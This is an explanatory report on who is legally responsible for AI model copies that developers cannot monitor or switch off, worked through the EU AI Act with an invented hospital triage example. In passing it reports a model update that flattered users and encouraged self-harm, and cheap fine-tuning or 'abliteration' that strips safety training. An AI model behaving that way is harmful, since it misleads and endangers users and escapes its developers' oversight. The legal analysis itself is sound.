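# Who Is Legally Responsible for AI Model Copies the Developer Cannot Control

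## How copies leave a developer's reach and what the law can then assign

Responsibility for harm caused by an artificial intelligence model is set by regulation, court judgments and contracts. Regulators enforce duties on the companies that build and use models, courts award compensation to people who suffer injury or loss, and companies agree by contract who will bear which costs. These rules are easiest to apply to a company that runs its own model and sells access over the internet, because it can monitor how customers use the model and can withdraw it. Many models now run elsewhere because their developers (the organisations that trained them) have published them for download, installed them on customers' servers, given them to cloud companies or had them stolen.

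A *copy beyond reach* is a working copy of a model that its developer cannot monitor, change or switch off. The developer may understand a fault in such a copy better than anyone and still be unable to correct it. Legislators and courts then have to decide who has which duties and who pays. This may involve three different organisations, where one understands the fault, another can switch the copy off, and a third has the money.

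### What a copy consists of

A trained model is essentially a file of weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, a guide for general readers, describes these as billions of numerical parameters, adjusted during training, that represent the model's knowledge. A much smaller program runs the model. It loads the weights, turns the user's text into numbers, and multiplies those numbers by the weights layer by layer to calculate a probability for each possible next fragment of text. It then picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

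Running a model does not require a connection to the developer. The software is free to download, so anyone with the weights file and strong enough hardware can run the whole model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes tools such as Ollama and LM Studio, which run compressed models on consumer hardware, without the monitoring that a cloud service allows. Serving and adapting the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the research group Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI. A hospital group with its own data centre might be able to do this, but a person with a laptop could not.

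According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that keeps the weights on its own machines can monitor use, set rate limits, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model, and a download removes all of these controls for that copy. Whoever holds the weights can also leave out the filters that screen questions and answers, because these are separate programs. Researchers have proposed encrypting weights so that they run only with an authorised key, but Tse and colleagues say that nobody has yet demonstrated this at the scale of the leading models.

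### Four ways out

**Published weights.** An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it hosted itself. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier one. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

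The developer of a published model can still take the file off its own page and ask hosting sites to do the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates delisting as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though a determined person can still find a copy that somebody has saved or uploaded elsewhere. The developer can also post a warning and publish a corrected version, which helps only the users who adopt it. Because a download need not create a customer relationship, the developer has no account to suspend and often has nobody in particular to warn. If the weights came with a licence, the developer may be able to sue over any breach it discovers.

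**Weights on a customer's own systems.** When a model runs on a customer's own systems, the developer may keep nothing but the customer relationship and the contract. The best public evidence comes from a dispute between Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense, which now uses the name Department of War. The department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, partly on the theory that the company could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), dated 27 August, set that label aside and described how the arrangement worked. After supplying the model, Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" it. Nor could it see the department's prompts or the risk scores that a monitoring tool gave them. The court called the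 company's ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare "a purely contractual limit".

Anthropic also could not repair a model in place. It had to train and supply a complete replacement, which cloud providers and the department tested before the department approved it. So even when a customer cooperates, the developer has to wait for the customer to install the fix.

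These facts came largely from a declaration filed by Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to show that it lacked control. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company had also told a federal appeals court in April that it had no visibility and no "kill switch". But the government did not rebut the evidence, and it later told the district court that real-time access was not its true concern. It now worried about the next version that Anthropic might deliver.

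In a second ruling, on 25 September 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation of Anthropic under a different statute, by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority reasoned that Anthropic had "manipulated" the product within the meaning of that statute by training restrictions into Claude, whatever its motive. The decision concerned government purchasing, not compensation for injuries. Still, a developer that cannot control a running copy has already shaped how it behaves, and a court can attach legal consequences to that shaping.

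**Weights with a cloud partner.** The Pentagon used Claude through Anthropic's partner platforms, so the same case shows how little a developer may control when another company does the hosting, at least for classified work. A developer can have more influence over ordinary commercial hosting. The district court also described a 2025 episode in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the general commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic resolved the problem by working with its third-party partners and the government.

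The company that operates the machines is the one that can suspend an account or replace one version of the model with another. Its contract with the developer determines whether it must do so when the developer asks. A copy on those machines is beyond the developer's reach to the extent that the company is unable or unwilling to act.

**Stolen weights.** A thief gets the same file as a customer but agrees to no terms. The developer may not know about the theft, and if it does, it has no account to close and nobody to notify. It can go to the police, warn the public, and sue if it can identify the holder. Gomes lists intellectual property claims as the legal remedy for "model extraction", but groups extraction with distillation, which means training a new model on another model's outputs. Distillation doesn't involve taking the file, though the culprit is about as hard to find in both cases.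 Embedded fingerprints can help show which original a copy descends from, but Tse and colleagues warn that a person with some skill can defeat them.

### Changing the copy

Anyone who holds a model's weights can also alter them. One way is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data so that it behaves differently, for example to sort hospital notes or answer in Welsh. This usually takes a tiny amount of data compared with the original training. Here, an *adapter* is a person or firm that fine-tunes or otherwise changes someone else's model before others use it.

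Gomes cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, at a cost of under $0.20, was enough to compromise a model's safety training. The attack at that price used OpenAI's own paid fine-tuning service, so hosted models are vulnerable too. Tse and colleagues add that ordinary, harmless data can also weaken safety training by accident. Some people remove it on purpose, and CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", slang for a model that has lost its ability to refuse requests.

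This creates two problems for the law. First, the copy that does the harm may differ from the one the developer tested. Second, several statutes classify models, or changes to models, by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Compute is a workable sign of how capable a new model is likely to be, but it can be a very poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. Gomes calls the result a regulatory blind spot.

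### Duties, damages and promises

Responsibility for a copy comes in three kinds, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating them as one.

Regulatory duties are owed to the state. A company may have to test a model before release, keep records or report a serious incident. A regulator can usually penalise a failure even if nobody was hurt, and the fine goes into public funds. Statutes assign these duties to named roles. The EU AI Act, for instance, distinguishes a "provider", roughly whoever puts a system on the market under its own name, from a "deployer", who uses one professionally.

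An injured person can ask a court to make whoever is liable pay for the loss. Contract terms between firms can shift an actual or likely loss from one firm to another, but they ordinarily cannot take away the rights of someone who never signed.

Each kind of responsibility has its own test, so different parties can be responsible in the same case. Suppose a statute requires a hospital to supervise a diagnostic tool and the hospital fails to do so. The regulator fines the hospital. The injured patient sues the tool's supplier, perhaps because the tool was defective and that claim is easier to prove. The supplier pays, then recovers the money from a company that sold it a component and had promised to cover such claims. None of the three had to control the tool at the time of the injury to end up paying.

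Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that regulation assumes the responsible party both knows the risks and can control them, but an AI supply chain splits that knowledge and control among several parties. The developer knows the model's limitations but not how people will use it. The firm that adapts the model customises it for the setting in which harm occurs, often with less technical skill than the developer. The final user understands its own purposes best but may not know about failures the developer has already seen. Putting the whole burden on any one of them makes it liable for things outside its knowledge and control. Reed and colleagues prefer to leave the regulated user primarily responsible and give the others a share that matches their contribution, knowledge and power to prevent the harm.

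One argument for heavier duties on developers is that a developer that cannot control a copy today may still have had control the day before release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that every earlier precaution matters more because publication is irreversible. On that view, the law can fairly require a developer to test, document or withhold a model before release, even if the developer can do nothing afterwards, but it cannot fairly require the developer to stop the copy. According to Tse and colleagues, it is still an open question who should pay when someone deliberately modifies a published model to do harm.

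### The vocabulary of dividing a loss

To hold a defendant liable for *negligence*, a claimant must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. A developer with no access to a copy can argue that it could not have prevented the injury, and the claimant will answer that it should have tested more before release or warned people afterwards.

Under *strict liability* for defective products, a manufacturer can be liable even if it was careful. The claimant generally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The parties then argue about whether the product was defective, when it became defective, and which company counts as its maker.

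Suppose a court awards a patient $10 million and finds the developer 20% to blame, the adapter 50% and the hospital 30%.

Under *joint and several liability*, the patient can collect the full $10 million from any one of the three. The one that pays can usually recover the others' shares from them, but bears the loss if they have no money. Under pure *relative fault*, each pays only its own share: $2 million, $5 million and $3 million. If the adapter is bankrupt, the patient does not recover its $5 million share.

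An *indemnity* is a promise by one party to bear another's losses from specified claims. The adapter might promise to pay any judgment against the hospital that results from a fault in the adapter's software. The patient can still sue the hospital, which can then recover from the adapter only what the adapter's assets and insurance will cover.

### An invented example

In this invented case, a developer with annual revenue of more than $500 million trains a general-purpose model using 1.2×10^26 FLOP and publishes the weights. An adapter downloads them and fine-tunes the model into a tool for hospitals, using a further 10^21 FLOP, or about 1/120,000 of the original compute. A hospital installs the tool on its own servers and uses it to rank emergency patients by urgency and, separately, to rank job applicants.

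The tool ranks an emergency patient too low, and the patient is injured. It also ranks a job applicant low, and the hospital unlawfully rejects the applicant. The developer then learns of the fault but cannot stop the tool.

The facts do not establish whether the fault was in the published weights or arose during fine-tuning. In a real case, perhaps nobody would know at first, and the parties would have reason to disagree.

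The developer can post a warning and publish corrected weights. Those weights will not contain the adapter's work, so the adapter would have to fine-tune again and send the hospital a new version. The adapter at least knows who its customer is. But the tool runs on the hospital's machines, so only the hospital can turn it off today, and it may see no reason to do so until somebody tells it about the fault.

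## Providers, deployers and substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act would require the adapter in the invented example to correct or recall the patient-ranking tool, and the hospital to stop using it. The developer would have much lighter duties. Lawmakers have postponed all these duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

The Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. A system is a working product built around a model, with an interface and usually a purpose, so a developer that publishes only a model's weights has not supplied a system. A different chapter covers the duties of general-purpose model developers and the compute test under which someone who adapts a model can become a model provider.

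The Act's strictest rules for AI systems apply to "high-risk" ones. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that need an outside assessment under EU safety laws such as the one on medical devices. Others have a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes recruitment, education and law enforcement. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must manage its risks, check the data behind it, document it and make human oversight possible. The provider must then show in a *conformity assessment* that the system meets the requirements. Depending on the system, the provider does this assessment itself or pays an independent body to do it.

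### When the duties start

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, moved the start date for the Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for products under the safety laws to 2 August 2028. In the law's introductory recitals, lawmakers blamed delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to Legal 500's note for businesses, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, and companies should not count on another delay because the new dates do not depend on when the standards come out.

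A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit before the relevant date can also keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. So a tool that the adapter first sells in 2026 and never changes could remain outside the high-risk duties permanently. Systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply even if their design never changes.

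A significant change to the design ends the concession, but it is unclear whether a safety repair counts as one. If it does, an adapter that rebuilds an old tool on corrected weights would take on the full set of duties, which it could avoid by leaving the fault in place. This would discourage adapters from fixing copies that nobody can repair remotely.

### Who counts as a provider

The Act's definitions, which appear on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, settle who has which duties. Four of them matter here:

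- A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or gets somebody else to develop it, and then markets it or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark. Giving it away free makes no difference.
- A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.
- A downstream provider is the provider of a system that has a model built into it. The model may be its own or one that it obtained from another company "based on contractual relations".
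- A substantial modification is a later change to a system that its provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed.

The definition of a provider depends on two other terms. "Placing on the market" means supplying something in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. "Putting into service" means supplying a system to a deployer for its first use, or for the supplier's own use. A company that builds a tool only for itself can therefore be a provider.

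None of these definitions refers to control over a running copy. A company becomes a provider by supplying a product under its name, and it remains one after the product is on someone else's servers. A cloud company does not become a copy's provider merely because it could switch the copy off.

Theft seems different because the victim has not supplied anything. If a thief takes the weights of an unreleased model and sells a recruitment tool built on them, the thief is the provider of that tool. This is legally correct but will be of little use to a regulator who cannot find the thief.

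Publishing a finished tool free of charge does not stop someone from being its provider. The Act exempts many AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but not high-risk ones.

### How somebody else becomes the provider

A firm that did not build a high-risk system can still become its provider. Under Article 25(1), as it stands on the European Commission's *Article 25* page after the Omnibus, this happens to a distributor, importer, deployer or anyone else who does one of three things:

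1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
2. It makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system is still high-risk afterwards.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, such as a general-purpose chatbot, so that it becomes high-risk.

Rebranding is the simplest of these and the only one where the text lets contracts allocate the obligations differently. A hospital chain that sells the adapter's tool under its own label could therefore agree that the adapter will keep doing the compliance work.

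Whether a modification is substantial depends partly on what the original provider planned. Suppose the adapter expects each hospital to retrain the tool on its own patient records and assesses the tool on that basis. A hospital that retrains the tool within the planned limits has not made a substantial modification. If the adapter never considered retraining, the same work could make the hospital a provider.

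A company can change an AI system's purpose without changing the underlying model. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool on top of it. The tool sends the system a job description and a batch of CVs, and the system returns a ranked shortlist. The company has become the provider of a high-risk system, even though it has not altered the model's weights. Daniel Schnurr of the University of Regensburg wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank.

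Schnurr then considers a harder case, in which the company gives all its employees the chat system as a general assistant and HR staff start using it to summarise CVs or compare candidates, while still ranking them by hand. It is unclear whether this makes the company a provider. If it does, a great many employers will be providers without having decided to become one.

Article 25 also makes a product manufacturer the provider of a high-risk AI system if the system is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws and goes on sale or into service under the manufacturer's name.

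### What the first provider still owes

When someone else becomes the provider in one of the three ways, the first provider stops being the provider of that specific system but must still cooperate with the new one. The Omnibus specified that this cooperation includes, where relevant, technical documentation good enough to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation. Trade secrets and intellectual property remain protected.

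The first provider can refuse to cooperate or hand over documents if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. CERRE complains that the Act doesn't settle where such a ban has to appear or whether technical safeguards have to back it up. The exception also makes the whole paragraph of the Act inapplicable, including the sentence that releases the first provider from its role. On a literal reading, a company that banned high-risk uses would remain the provider of a tool that somebody built in defiance of the ban, and so would be worse off for having imposed it. The rest of the exception is only about cooperation and documents, so regulators will presumably confine it to those.

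Article 25(4) requires a company that supplies something used in a high-risk system to make a written agreement with the provider of that system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The 2024 version covered AI systems, tools, services, components and processes, and the Omnibus added AI models.

People who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the written agreement requirement. A programmer who gives away a data-cleaning library, for example, does not need an agreement with every hospital supplier that uses it. But the exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models. On its face, the rule therefore requires the developer of an open-weight general-purpose model to have a written agreement with every adapter that builds a high-risk system on it, including adapters the developer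 does not know about.

A developer might satisfy this requirement with a standard document that every downloader accepts along with the licence, setting out what information and help the developer will provide. It is unsettled whether regulators would accept this. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may publish voluntary model terms for suppliers' contracts, which could help.

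Banning high-risk use does not clearly release the developer from this duty either. As CERRE points out, the right to refuse cooperation appears in the paragraph on first providers but not in the one on suppliers. An adapter that ignored the ban would still be in a weak position to demand help.

### Who must act when a system turns dangerous

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately make it comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must also tell distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system also endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and notify the authorities.

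Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and monitor how the system performs. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, tell the provider or distributor and the authority.

The deployer must also report any *serious incident* immediately, first to the provider. The definition includes serious harm to a person's health and a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, so both the patient's injury and the unlawful rejection of the job applicant could qualify.

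Under Article 79, a national market surveillance authority, which polices product safety, can evaluate a system it suspects is dangerous. If it finds a breach, it must order the relevant operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the operator does not do enough, the authority can restrict or ban the system on its national market or have it recalled. "Operator" includes deployers as well as providers, so there is a good argument that the authority can act directly against the hospital that runs the machine. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 79, though an authority can hardly find a breach of the high-risk duties before they apply.

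Under the Omnibus, the AI Office alone supervises most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The exceptions include products covered by the safety laws. In the invented example, the developer and the adapter are different companies, so a national authority would supervise the adapter and the hospital, while the Commission alone would supervise the developer's model. A national regulator investigating the injury would therefore have no direct authority over the model, where the fault may have begun.

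According to *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), the maximum fine for breaking the rules on high-risk systems is €15 million or 3% of global annual revenue, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small or medium-sized one. A company with 100 employees and €20 million in revenue that adapts a model would therefore face at most €600,000. Each country decides whether and how far its public bodies can be fined, so a public hospital might face no fine.

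### Can a provider comply without access to the copy?

Article 20 appears to require the adapter to do things it cannot do, such as disabling a tool on the hospital's machines. Withdrawal doesn't help either, because the Act defines it as stopping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and this copy has already been delivered. That leaves correcting the tool or recalling it.

The recall duty is easier to meet than it sounds, because the Act defines recall as any measure "aiming to achieve" the return of the system, its removal from service or the disabling of its use. Under that wording, a notice instructing the hospital to shut the tool down is a recall, even if the hospital ignores it. Article 20 also lets the provider choose among the remedies "as appropriate". As with the Pentagon's copies of Claude, the adapter can prepare a corrected version, but the customer has to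 install it.

The Act also requires the hospital itself to suspend a dangerous system. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, but the provider doesn't have to keep an off switch of its own.

There are two good objections to this reading. First, "aiming" describes what kind of measure counts as a recall, not how hard the provider has to try. An authority could reasonably expect more than one email to an old address, such as repeated contact, a replacement version and confirmation that the hospital has installed it. Second, the provider chose how to distribute its product. Providers must run a post-market monitoring system, which the Act defines as collecting and reviewing experience from use to spot when something needs fixing. An adapter that ships a tool with no way of getting reports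 back from the hospital may have failed in that duty long before anyone is hurt.

Lawmakers have considered this problem in at least one place, the Omnibus's ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, which also covers some general systems that lack reasonable safeguards. In the recital on that ban, they distinguished providers "retaining effective control", for instance through a web interface, from others. They also said that corrective measures must be reasonable in light of how the provider released the system, and gave open-source releases as an example. Lawyers for a provider will argue that the same limit should apply to Article 20. Their opponents can reply that lawmakers wrote the limit for one prohibition and did not add it to Article 20, although they were amending the same Act. Providers seem to have the stronger argument, because the phrase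 "as appropriate" in Article 20 already leaves room for reasonableness. No court can have decided the question, since the Article 20 duty does not yet apply.

The hardest case is an adapter that publishes its finished tool for anyone to download. It is still the provider, but it doesn't know who the deployers are. It can take the file down, post a warning, publish a fix and notify the authority, which might be enough to comply with Article 20.

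The supplier agreements required by Article 25(4) come closer to being impossible, because it is hard to see how a developer could negotiate with downloaders it cannot identify.

### The patient-ranking tool

Annex III lists both emergency patient triage and ranking job applicants, so both uses of the hospital's tool are high-risk and fall under the December 2027 date. The patient-ranking use may also be a medical device that needs an outside assessment, which would make it high-risk by the other route, with its date of August 2028. Under the Omnibus, a system covered both ways must follow the assessment procedure in the product law. It is less clear which date applies, so a cautious adapter would prepare for December 2027.

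The Omnibus requires the Commission to adopt rules by 2 August 2027 that can limit several of the Act's duties, including those in Articles 20 and 25, where product law already gives equivalent protection. The recall duty for a triage tool may therefore come mainly from medical-device law.

The adapter is the provider of the hospital tool because it developed the tool and supplied it to the hospital under its own name, which is all that Article 3 requires. The developer published a model, and there was no system until the adapter built the tool. The adapter would still be the provider if it had done no fine-tuning and had simply wrapped the published model in triage software.

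Article 25(1) doesn't apply, because each of its three routes starts from a system already on the market. Only firms that became providers through Article 25(1) have a right to cooperation from the first provider, including the newly required disclosure of known failure modes. A company that turns the developer's finished chatbot into a triage tool could claim this cooperation, unless the developer had banned such uses. Our adapter cannot claim it because it started from raw weights, so it has to rely on the supplier agreement in Article 25(4), if it has one, and on whatever the rules for general-purpose models require.

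Suppose there is no adapter, and the hospital downloads the weights and fine-tunes them itself. The hospital has developed a system and put it into service for its own use, so it is both provider and deployer. Again, Article 25(1) is unnecessary. The hospital would have to do the conformity assessment, documentation and monitoring, which is a heavy burden for a hospital, but the duty to disable the tool would fall on an organisation that can do it.

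The result is different if the hospital buys the adapter's finished tool and then fine-tunes it further on its own records. The tool is already a high-risk system, so the hospital becomes the provider of its version if the fine-tuning is a substantial modification. It is one if the adapter did not plan for the change and the change affects accuracy, for example by making the tool worse at ranking elderly patients. The adapter is then no longer the provider of that version but must still cooperate. It can't refuse, because the right to refuse applies only when a provider has prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one, and this tool was high-risk from the start.

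If the adapter sold the tool for both triage and recruitment, it is the provider for both. If it sold the tool only for triage and the hospital decided to try it on CVs, the hospital may have become the provider for recruitment. The rule on changes of purpose covers only systems that were not already high-risk, so the hospital would have to come under the rule on substantial modification. CERRE assumes that a shift from one listed use to another is substantial. However, the definition requires "a change to an AI system", and a hospital that just pastes CVs into an unaltered tool can argue that it has changed nothing. If that argument fails, the same copy has two providers, the adapter for triage and the hospital for recruitment.

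When the developer discovers the fault, these rules do not clearly require it to tell anyone. Article 20 does not apply because the developer is not the provider of the tool. An Article 25(4) agreement might include a promise to pass on safety information, but an anonymous download is unlikely to have come with one. If the developer posts a warning, the adapter has reason to think its tool is defective and must investigate, correct or recall the tool, and inform the hospital. Once the hospital has reason to think the tool is dangerous, it must suspend its use.

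The hospital may suspend the tool sooner. If a nurse notices that very sick patients keep ending up low in the queue, the hospital has enough reason to do so, whatever the developer does.

### How big a change is substantial?

The outcome for the hospital that retrains the adapter's tool depends on whether the retraining is a "substantial" modification, and most of CERRE's paper is about how hard that word is to apply. In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer uses a high-risk system to screen applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department then extends the system to internal promotions, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. These changes are very likely a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate them.

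It is less clear whether smaller changes count as substantial modifications. The retailer might use the unchanged system for all its vacancies, retrain it on the last 12 months of applications, or lower the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings. Lowering the cut-off involves no new data or code, but it can change who gets an interview. The vendor might also replace the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer one, a routine kind of software update.

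Schnurr's other case is a hospital where several AI systems use each other's outputs. One estimates the risk of surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm when a patient deteriorates on the ward. The vendor of the risk estimator recalibrates it on newer patients, following a plan that it declared in advance, and its accuracy for elderly patients improves. The alarm system now receives scores that mean something slightly different from the ones its maker tested it on, so it may perform worse although nobody has changed it. No single change is substantial, so nobody becomes a new provider. A model copy can become dangerous in this way even if its holder never modifies it.

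The paper also criticises the lack of communication between the companies involved. The Act does not appear to require a firm that modifies a system to tell the original provider, which may be unable to monitor what thousands of customers do with its product. General-purpose systems have never had a conformity assessment for a particular purpose, so there is no baseline against which to measure a change. The problem is worse with systems that can plan and use tools on their own, since one of them might take on a high-risk task that nobody assigned to it.

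Companies already reach different conclusions about their role under the Act. Endal and colleagues, who work in legal compliance, describe two companies that put their own software around other firms' models without retraining them. One sells a chatbot platform under a new name and counts as a downstream provider. The other, the Swiss company Unique AI, builds tools for banks and obtained a legal opinion that it is usually a distributor, which carries lighter duties. The technical work sounds very similar in the two descriptions, and both companies had professional advice. Both also exclude high-risk uses, so the classification has little effect on them for now, but a mistake would matter more for a hospital supplier.

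CERRE wants the AI Office to issue guidance that engineers can use. It should give criteria for when a change creates new or greater risks, and list examples on each side of the line, as EU guidance on medical-device software already does. It should also clarify what cooperation involves and who has to notify whom. Schnurr argues that routine updates should normally stay outside the rule, because companies that fear a fresh assessment may stop improving their products. He suggests a periodic check on the combined effect of small updates, to prevent a long series of them from adding up to a different product.

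Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that gave the project support or input, though the paper states that they bear no responsibility for its contents. Large software companies would benefit from a high threshold, so the advice on routine updates deserves some caution. The argument about discouraging repairs is still serious, particularly for copies that only become safer if someone updates them. The periodic check would also cost the same companies money. The paper is less useful for software that its provider can no longer see, since a periodic check only works if someone keeps track of the changes.

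The European Commission planned guidelines for 2026 on responsibilities along the supply chain and on substantial modification. It has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, but the other two sets were still forthcoming when CERRE's paper came out, around June. They are probably still unpublished. In late November 2026 the Commission's page on Article 25 linked to no guidelines, although its page on the definitions linked to guidelines on what an AI system is. This is weak evidence, since web pages can be out of date.

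The Omnibus does require the Commission to publish guidance on post-market monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027. That guidance would be an obvious place to explain what a provider has to do about a system running on a customer's own servers, and providers would then have three months to arrange it.

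## General-purpose models under the EU AI Act and the one-third compute test

Unlike the high-risk rules for the hospital tool, the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models already apply. They have covered any company that releases such a model in the EU since 2 August 2025, though companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models released before that date. In the invented example, these duties fall on the developer. The adapter would take on similar duties only if it had used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model, and it used 1/120,000 of that amount.

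### Why models have their own rules

The high-risk rules depend on a system's purpose, so the law can specify what a company selling a patient-ranking tool must test. A general-purpose model has no specific purpose. The same weights may end up in a triage tool and a children's toy, built by companies the developer has never heard of, and a flaw in the weights can reach both products. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's provider has a particular responsibility towards companies that build on it, because they need a good understanding of the model to meet their own obligations.

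Some dangers also come from what a model can do, regardless of which product contains it. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers the Commission expects providers of the most advanced models to address, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control.

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks, but sets no compute threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model probably qualifies if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it, roughly the compute needed for a model with a billion parameters, and it can generate language, or images or video from text. There are exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that can only play chess does not qualify, however much compute was used to train it. The guidelines do not bind companies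 or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

A developer becomes a model's provider when it first supplies the model in the EU. According to the European Commission, it can do this by uploading the weights to a public repository, offering the model through a cloud service or copying it onto a customer's own infrastructure. If the repository belongs to someone else, the provider is still the developer, not the hosting site. So a developer that deliberately lets copies leave its control remains responsible for the model.

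Stolen models are harder to fit into the Act's definition of a provider, who must have developed the model, or had it developed, and put it on the market. A thief who uploads stolen weights did not develop the model, and the developer did not put that copy on the market. If the developer had never released the model, the model may have no provider.

### What the developer owes after publication

Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to:

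- keep technical documentation on its training, testing and evaluation, for the AI Office to see on request
- give companies that build the model into their products information about its capabilities and limitations
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Under Article 54, a provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

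Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. These providers must evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce the risks the models pose across the EU. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and tampering.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that this is the most concrete of several criteria for classifying a model as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), the developer's own fine-tuning probably counts towards the total because a recital in the Act names fine-tuning explicitly.

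The developer in the example used 1.2×10^26 FLOP, 12 times the threshold. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that it will cross the threshold, which may be before training ends. It can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but not that its safeguards make the model safe. The Commission says that a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing. This position is sensible for weights that anyone can download, because anyone who downloads them can also remove the safeguards.

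These duties continue after publication. The Commission treats a model as the same model "throughout its development, market availability, and use", and expects the provider to keep assessing its risks and updating its documentation for that whole period.

This matters when the developer learns of the fault in the example. The high-risk rules do not clearly require it to tell anyone, but the rules for general-purpose models come closer to doing so. The developer must keep the information it gives other companies up to date, which arguably includes disclosing a known failure to recognise very sick patients. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Commission reads that duty as covering any model malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to certain harms, including serious harm to someone's health. The patient's injury seems to qualify if the fault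 was in the published weights. If the adapter introduced the fault, the developer can argue that its own model did not malfunction.

Neither duty ensures that the hospital is warned, because an updated document helps only the companies that check it again, and the AI Office might not know which companies have used the weights.

The reporting duty also covers the theft of a model's weights, which the AI Office regards as a serious incident even if the thief has not yet used them.

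### The one-third test

Under the Act's recitals, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act does not specify when the person who fine-tuned it becomes a provider. If every fine-tune counted, thousands of small firms and hobbyists would have duties meant for large developers. In section 3.2 of the guidelines, the Commission says that someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification leads to "a significant change in the model's generality ...".

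The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the adapter used more than a third of the compute that went into training the original model. If the adapter does not know that figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

| Original model | Adapter becomes a provider above | An adapter that used 10^21 FLOP falls short by a factor of |
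|---|---|---|
| 1.2×10^26 FLOP, figure known | 4×10^25 FLOP | 40,000 |
| Systemic risk, figure unknown | about 3.3×10^24 FLOP | about 3,300 |
| No systemic risk, figure unknown | about 3.3×10^22 FLOP | about 33 |

The adapter in the example used far less compute than the one-third threshold, whichever figure applies, so it is not the provider of the model. It is still the provider of the hospital tool built on that model.

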